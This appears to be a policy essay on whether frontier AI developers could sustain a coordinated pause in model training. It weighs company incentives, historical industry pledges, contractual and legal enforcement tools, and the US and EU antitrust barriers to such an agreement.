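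Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the chips for the next stage. Another thought someone inside would expose a fake delay. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, and without inspectors, rivals in a real pause would have the same problem.

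The delay may also have had only a small effect, which Lifland put at two or three days. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research would have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff period. Lifland expects this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

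These episodes show that a frontier company can stop a large project for several weeks, even while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence about a year-long pause, because in each case the company chose what to stop and could start again whenever it liked.

Reputation gives companies another reason to keep a promise. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and Mowshowitz worries that applicants may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Still, companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and a company that broke a pause would presumably lose some of them.

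Anthropic staff have already shown they will speak out. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Axios reports. But Hubinger stayed, and Anthropic kept training models. In November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, which went ahead. Staff and protesters may have more influence over a company that has broken a specific promise than over one that is merely going too fast.

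### Investors, outsiders and China

Financial incentives work against a pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Even spread over ten years, that would be more than $50 billion a year. They conclude that investors have bet on speed and won't let the companies slow down.

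That may be too strong, because a company that has stopped training can still sell access to its existing models. OpenAI already uses about half of its computing power to serve users. A paused company could also use its training chips to serve users, but customers might not pay for that much more use of an ageing model, especially if a rival outside the pause had a better one.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the delay became public. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered. Either way, one morning's trading is a poor guide to how they would react to a twelve-month delay. A listed company also has to keep explaining itself to shareholders, who can sell at any time.

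Companies outside the pause are a bigger problem, because inspectors have no access to them and they haven't broken any promise. In Gan's model, each additional lab makes the others more reluctant to slow down. A racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut the hazard by at least 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown, so a pause might begin with Meta still training. The signatories would then lose ground to Meta every month, even if they were honest with one another.

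Competition from China limits how long a company-level pause could last. According to Amodei, American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States could not pause as long as China kept going, Axios reports. If Chinese developers hadn't signed, the American companies would probably start preparing to resume well before the year was over.

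### CFCs, banks and gene synthesis

Companies in other industries have made promises that resemble parts of an AI pause. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress that year that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975.

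DuPont's promise, like Amodei's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely, left the company to judge the evidence. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not yet call for dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the Northern Hemisphere, and within the month DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs. By then governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, which would restrict DuPont's competitors too, and DuPont was developing substitutes it could sell. The company kept its promise fourteen years after making it, when doing so had become much cheaper.

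The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Its members promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and the other five of the six largest American banks followed within about a month. Republican politicians had been attacking the alliance, with some accusing it of breaking antitrust law. Canadian banks left next, and then HSBC, Barclays and UBS. The remaining members loosened the rules, but the alliance closed in October 2025.

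A bank could leave the alliance just by announcing it, and each departure made the next one easier. An AI pause might collapse faster, because a company that leaves gains an advantage over those that stay. The banks left after a change in American politics, many without any law requiring it. Anthropic resisted heavier pressure in its dispute with the Pentagon, but a pause would hold only if every large signatory resisted as firmly.

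Gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, have done better. A customer could misuse the DNA to build a dangerous virus, so since 2009 leading suppliers have screened orders and customers under a common protocol. Their consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The screening has lasted because it is cheap, the companies can still sell to almost everyone, and no supplier wants to have helped start an epidemic.

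But a pledge can last without working. In a test that MIT researchers published in 2024, 36 of 38 DNA suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The suppliers were still screening orders, but their screening was easy to evade, and few outsiders had checked it.

A pause on training is closest to the banking case, because it is expensive to keep and easy to abandon. Admitting inspectors is more like gene screening, because it takes away little of a company's business. The DuPont case is a warning about promises that depend on the company's own reading of the evidence. It also suggests that companies find it easier to stop when they have something else to sell and a treaty binds their rivals.

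### What companies could sustain by themselves

Companies could probably keep the less demanding promises for years and the more demanding ones for months. The durations below are rough judgments based on the cases above. They assume that the leading American developers have all signed, that inspectors are in place, and that no government is trying to stop the pause.

| Act | Plausible duration without a state | Main reason it would end |
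|---|---|---|
| Admitting inspectors | Years | A company finds them intrusive or objects to a report |
| Waiting before using a new model for research | A year or more, if the wait is short | A rival outside the agreement catches up |
| Stopping large training runs | About six months | China or another outsider gets close |
| Stopping all capability research | Weeks | Nobody can check it well enough |

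The model pledge's minimum pause of twelve months looks too long for companies acting alone. They could instead commit to six months, then continue the pause unless a majority voted to end it after reviewing the inspectors' findings and the latest evidence about outsiders. Six months would already be a big step, since the longest known halts in 2026 lasted weeks, and by most estimates it would end before Chinese developers could catch up.

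Six months without large training runs would gain less than six months for safety, because other research would continue. Stopping all capability research would gain more time, but the companies could not reliably check that the others had stopped, so they would soon suspect each other. It may work better to combine a six-month stop on large runs with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for any new model the companies had already trained. Lifland estimates that a wait of that length, if applied to every improvement throughout the takeoff period, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

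## What the law enforces and what it may forbid

A company would find it harder to break a pause if a court could order it to stop training. Several existing laws could give a pledge some force, although none was written for this purpose. But American antitrust law may make the pledge illegal. Even if no regulator objected, a company that wanted to resume training could use this as its defence, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts.

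### Contracts and deposits

A public promise is usually not a contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return. A company can turn its promises into a contract by signing an agreement with an outside auditor, who inspects its work in exchange for them. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggest contractual penalties for developers that break a pausing agreement and an independent arbitrator to settle disputes.

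Alaga and Schuett warn that it is often difficult to make a company perform a contract, so a developer could resume training and pay the damages. But a pause is easier to enforce than many promises, because a court only has to order the company not to do something. Judges routinely issue such orders, for example to prevent someone from disclosing a trade secret, but they dislike supervising complicated work. If waiting would cause harm that money couldn't repair, a judge could issue a temporary order within days or weeks, whereas a claim for damages would probably take years.

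The auditor would be a poor plaintiff in a damages claim because it loses almost nothing if company A secretly resumes training, while A's rivals B and C lose their competitive position. The contract could let B and C sue too, or fix the damages in advance. Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties large enough to make cheating prohibitively expensive, linked to the developer's revenue. American courts will enforce a fixed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. B and C's losses could justify a very large sum, but only if the contract is partly for their benefit, which makes it look more like an agreement among competitors.

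A deposit avoids most of the delay. Each company would place money with an escrow agent, who would pay it into a safety research fund if the registrar certified a breach. The company could still sue to get the money back, perhaps by arguing that the deposit was an illegal penalty, but it would be without the money in the meantime.

The deposit would have to be enormous. In Gan's model of the race, a lab that secretly finished a month early would raise its expected payoff by about 2.7% after allowing for the extra risk. If a company valued its stake at $500 billion, that month would be worth about $13 billion. If inspectors had an even chance of catching the company, the deposit would need to be about $27 billion to deter cheating. Few boards would agree to lock up that much money, so a realistic deposit would mainly discourage small breaches.

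Cloud companies could act even faster than an escrow agent. Alaga and Schuett suggest that they change their terms of service to restrict access to computing power during a pause. That could stop OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent most of their chips, but it wouldn't work on Google, which owns the chips it uses.

### Charters, investors and customers

A company could also put the pledge in its corporate charter, the founding document it files with the state. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a published statement of principles, not a corporate charter. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, changing a corporate charter normally requires votes by both the board and the shareholders, and the charter can require more than a simple majority. A pledge in the charter would therefore be much harder to drop than one in a board policy.

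Shareholders could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to block training that violated the charter, and the court can hear urgent cases within weeks. But shareholders may gain the most when the company resumes training, and rivals would normally have no right to sue. Anthropic could address this by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to enforce the charter clause and veto changes to it.

Under securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a case against a company for misleading investors, and so can investors who lost money as a result. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so it now makes statements to investors regularly. However, a company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind has not necessarily lied. Securities law works better against a company that says it has stopped when it hasn't.

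The registrar could require each company to publish a signed statement every month that it has done no training above the limit. A secret run would make that statement false. Investors' lawsuits over false statements take years, but executives might hesitate to sign something that could make them personally liable.

Consumer protection law works similarly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against deceptive claims, and customers can sometimes sue. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge let part of a lawsuit over Anthropic's advertising proceed because the ads were "plausibly misleading". That case is about how much use of Claude customers got for their money. A customer who sued over a broken pause would probably have to show that the promise affected their decision to subscribe and that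 they lost money as a result.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to making a company keep its own safety promises. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with New York's RAISE Act and proposals in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as state measures built around publishing safety frameworks.

The act, as California passed it in 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It applies to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same computing limit as in the model pledge. The act does not require anyone to pause, but a company that put its pledge in the framework would have a legal duty to follow it. The company could object that the framework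 is supposed to cover risks from its own models rather than its rivals' conduct, so the pledge should present the pause as a way to reduce the risks from the company's own models.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's reported computing agreements, spread over ten years, come to about $50 billion a year, so $1 million pays for about ten minutes of computing. Even if a court counted every day of training as a separate violation, the penalties for a full year would total $365 million, less than 1% of the computing bill.

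The company can also amend its framework at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval and the act sets no waiting period. On a plain reading, a company could delete its pledge and resume training the same day, without publishing anything for 30 days. The attorney general might argue that an unpublished change doesn't count, but the legislature could remove the doubt by providing that any weakening of a pause pledge takes effect only 90 days after publication.

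The act may be more useful for detecting a breach than for punishing one. It bars materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework and protects certain safety employees who report violations or serious dangers. If the framework included the pledge, an employee who reported a secret training run would have a stronger claim to that protection.

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

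| Tool | Who can act | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an auditor | The auditor, and rivals if the contract lets them | An order to stop, or damages | Weeks for an order, years for damages |
| Deposit | The escrow agent, once the registrar certifies a breach | Loss of the deposit | Days |
| Corporate charter | Shareholders, or a trust with the right to sue | An order to stop | Weeks or months |
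| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | Penalties or damages for misleading statements | Years |
| Consumer protection law | The FTC, state attorneys general and some customers | Orders or refunds for deceptive claims | Months or years |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Months or years |

A contract with a deposit is the best of these tools because it can stop a company quickly and doesn't depend on a public official or an unhappy shareholder, but it is also the most at risk under antitrust law.

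### A pause as an output restriction

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges assess most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their purpose. One of these is an output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

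A court might still apply the rule of reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that judges sometimes decline to use the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry couldn't offer its product without some restraint. Sports leagues, for example, need common rules to have a game to sell. AI companies can't easily make this second argument, since they already sell models without a pause. The argument from inexperience is more promising, since judges have seen few agreements to delay research for safety reasons, and a pause on training would leave existing models on sale.

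Antitrust enforcers have seen companies agree to delay research for worse reasons than safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced smog, and the companies settled. An AI company could argue that the carmakers delayed a safer product while a pause would delay a more dangerous one, but a judge applying the per se rule would not consider that difference.

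The Justice Department and the FTC can bring civil antitrust cases, and the department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue, as can private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. An administration that supports a pause therefore can't protect the companies from legal risk just by declining to bring cases.

### Four versions of coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's scheme starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same. They resume only after someone has investigated the problem and the models meet a safety threshold.

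Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | Why developers pause | Who checks | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Little, if each company decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | They have a contract with each other | The other developers | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
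| Mutual auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Required pausing | The law orders them to | A regulator | None |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because a single developer that didn't pause could still cause severe harm. They find the mutual auditor particularly promising in the near term, since its tests would be consistent and developers might accept it before legislators acted. Eventually they want a legal requirement. Antitrust risk is lowest at the two ends of the table, since voluntary pausing involves no agreement between companies and a legal requirement leaves them no choice.

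Under the auditor version, developers may not want one organisation to have so much power over their business. Developers that are behind might welcome a pause to catch up, while those in front might trigger one dishonestly to hold back their competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent testing and whistleblower protection to prevent this. An antitrust court would probably want similar evidence that the pause was not a way of protecting the leaders.

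The model pledge would be harder to defend than a mutual auditor's contract. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help a company argue for the rule of reason. But the model pledge takes effect when enough rivals have signed, even if nobody has found anything dangerous. Requiring an independent finding of serious risk before the pause begins would strengthen the companies' legal case, but it would bring back arguments over capability tests, which were among Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

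### Safety as a defence

In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its case.

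AI companies could reply that the risks are different. A client can inspect a bridge design or hire a better engineer, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe caused by someone else's AI system. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause that begins only after a failed evaluation, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers.

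Case law offers a little support for this. In 1993 a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider the social benefits of an agreement between MIT and other universities on financial aid. But in 2021, in a case about payments to college athletes, the Supreme Court again said that those who want special treatment for a social purpose should ask Congress. The AI companies have a better argument than the engineers had, but it is mostly an argument for changing the law, and a company's lawyers couldn't rely on a court to accept it.

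### A good pledge makes good evidence

Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause work, but they also help prove that the companies made an agreement. This is a problem for the admission test, because a plaintiff could use each of its requirements as evidence of an agreement.

| Requirement | What a plaintiff could argue |
|---|---|
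| Authority | The whole company joined the agreement, not just one executive |
| Defined act | The companies specified the output they would restrict |
| Observable condition | Each company stopped because its rivals would |
| Duration | Customers went without better models for at least this long |
| Verification | The companies were policing one another |
| Notice | The companies gave up their freedom to compete until the notice ran out |

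A vague statement is safer in court for the same reasons the registrar can't count it. If Hassabis says he would support a pause that every company and country joined, a plaintiff can't easily show what Google agreed to do.

Two other proposals for strengthening a pause create legal risk. One is for chip owners to promise not to supply developers outside the pause, but those developers could call it a boycott. Alaga and Schuett advise against retaliating against developers that don't take part. The other is to make a company that cheats tell its rivals what it learned, which may mean handing over commercially sensitive information.

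### Separate pledges to a public registrar

One possible solution is for each company to send its pledge to a registrar without talking to its rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest something similar, in which each developer signs its own contract with a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They imagine this would avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is more doubtful, because with a shared auditor one company's failed test would still make another company stop.

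American courts have found conspiracies among companies that each dealt only with an intermediary. Toy makers had each agreed with the retailer Toys "R" Us to limit their sales to discount warehouse clubs. In 2000, an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had also agreed with each other, partly because they had wanted assurances that their competitors would limit their sales too.

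A conditional pledge gives the same kind of assurance in writing. B tells everyone in its pledge that it will stop if A and C do, and the registrar then announces that all three have signed. Sealing the pledges until the threshold is met would not help much, since each company would still sign because it expected the others to. The trial rounds proposed earlier would be even riskier, because companies would revise their offers in response to each other's.

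A company might face legal trouble over a conditional pledge before anyone else signs. In 2006 the FTC reached a settlement with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had suggested terms for ending a price war with its only rival on a public call with analysts. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A public offer to stop training if others stop has a similar structure, though a better motive.

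Separate pledges are fairly safe only if each company makes its pledge independently of its rivals. A company can promise to admit inspectors, or to stop when its own models fail a test, whatever its rivals do. These promises would make a later pause easier to check, but they would not count toward the threshold, which includes only pledges that depend on what rivals do.

### The first lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services took some of these arguments to a California federal court, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs argue that the essay was an offer and the other leaders' replies were acceptance, so the companies made their agreement "in public". They are asking for triple damages and an order against the slowdown.

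The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a government waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They also cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and Lehane's confirmation the next day that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asking whether something is legal is sensible, but the lawsuit gives executives a reason to stop discussing the question in public.

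The plaintiffs face several difficulties. None of the replies said how much any company would slow down, and Musk's was three words long. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, so they will have to show that the companies did more than reach similar conclusions. They also have to put a value on models that nobody has built. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

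A signed pledge would remove the first of these difficulties. If the subscribers could point to a board resolution, a list of rivals and a starting date, they would not need to rely on social media posts to show that they had an agreement.

### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits and voids agreements between companies that restrict competition, including agreements to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required, although they had the technology. The Commission can fine companies, including American ones that sell in Europe, up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

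EU law allows a restrictive agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition. A short pause with independent inspections might satisfy the first three conditions, if the Commission accepted that safer development was a benefit to consumers. The fourth is harder to satisfy, because the pause works best when every leading developer joins.

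Alaga and Schuett recommend that developers make independent commitments to pause without discussing them, and that they leave their plans out of any messages about dangerous capabilities. In both Europe and the United States, this advice is of limited use for conditional pledges, because they are not independent.

A treaty could help protect a joint pause from EU competition law. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, Article 101 doesn't apply to agreements that only ensure compliance with precise requirements in a binding international treaty, even if a state has not fully implemented them. The passage is about sustainability, and it is unclear whether it would cover AI safety. But it gives companies a reason to prefer a pause treaty that is already in force to a contract among themselves.

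Europe's top competition official does not seem eager to help AI companies coordinate. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the official raised concerns about the need to regulate them, while a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

### A legal duty to stop

The surest solution is a law that requires companies to stop. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals, so Felstead concludes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear. If a host government ratified the pause treaty and ordered its developers to stop, their pledges would no longer need to be enforceable as contracts.

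Congress is not close to passing such a law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that Transformer published in December 2026, compares three proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what they could contribute to a pause:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
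- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would not by itself stop training.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act is the most useful of these for a pause, because a limit on capability growth could legally require companies to slow down together. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the six-month pause companies might manage by themselves.

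### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

Guidance could come sooner than a law. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry into new ones, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work, according to Felstead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still working on the update in July. They do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December.

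Reviving the old text would not help much. It gave some protection to collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, or to research projects that left at least three independent competitors. A pause among all the leading developers would fail both tests. In new guidelines, the agencies would have to explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan. The department can reply that it has no present intention to sue, reply that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. During the COVID-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer some requests within seven days, so the process can be quick when officials want. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have held back because an unclear answer could leave them worse off. Even a favourable letter would not stop a later administration,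 a state attorney general or a group of subscribers from suing.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI companies, and many thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries had often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably prevented the agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, in which case guidance could do little for a pause. The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic about joint safety work. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for it than the debate about a waiver suggests.

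### A narrow exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such a waiver would let companies discuss a pause, but it might not let them carry one out. If it were only a promise by federal officials not to sue, it would not affect private lawsuits like *Buist*.

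FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside the government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request a "ruse".

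Some members of Congress are open to a narrower measure. In July 2026, Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, and a House version followed the same day. The House version has five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill because they want to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work.

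The bill would give companies an affirmative defence, so they could still be sued but would win if they proved that they met its conditions. According to a summary from Senator Schiff's office (2026), companies would have to collaborate in good faith and "exclusively to address a covered AI-security risk". The summary's main example is Chinese developers copying American models, which is very different from a coordinated pause. But according to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill also covers "limited delays or restrictions", provided the companies notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could still stop conduct that harmed competition. A two-week delay to fix a security flaw might qualify, but it would be much harder to call a six-month halt by every leading developer limited.

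Felstead proposes a broader change to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already guarantees that courts will judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for companies that notify the government. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. The model pledge would need a specific safety trigger but few other changes to meet those terms.

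The president may already have another tool in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Felstead mentions. It lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives those companies an antitrust defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment, and unlike most of the act, it has no expiry date. A president who considered a pause necessary for national defence could try to use it, but officials would have to find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The administration is unlikely to try, because it calls an antitrust exemption moat-digging.

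### Making the pledge wait for permission

The drafter can reduce the risk by adding a legal condition to the model pledge:

> The Company's duty to stop begins only when a law, an exemption or an agreement under section 708 permits it to stop together with the other signatories.

Companies routinely sign merger agreements this way, completing the deal only after competition authorities approve it. Merging companies must act independently until that approval, so the pledge's signatories could admit inspectors before theirs but could not start slowing down together. The companies should get legal advice before negotiating the pledge, because the condition protects their discussions less than their later actions.

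With this condition, American companies could no longer start a pause without their government's permission. They would not need ratification, however, because the government could permit the pause without joining it or ordering anyone to stop. The written endorsement that gives a company's pledge full weight should therefore come with a valid antitrust exemption. Otherwise the registrar could give full weight to a pledge that a court would refuse to enforce.
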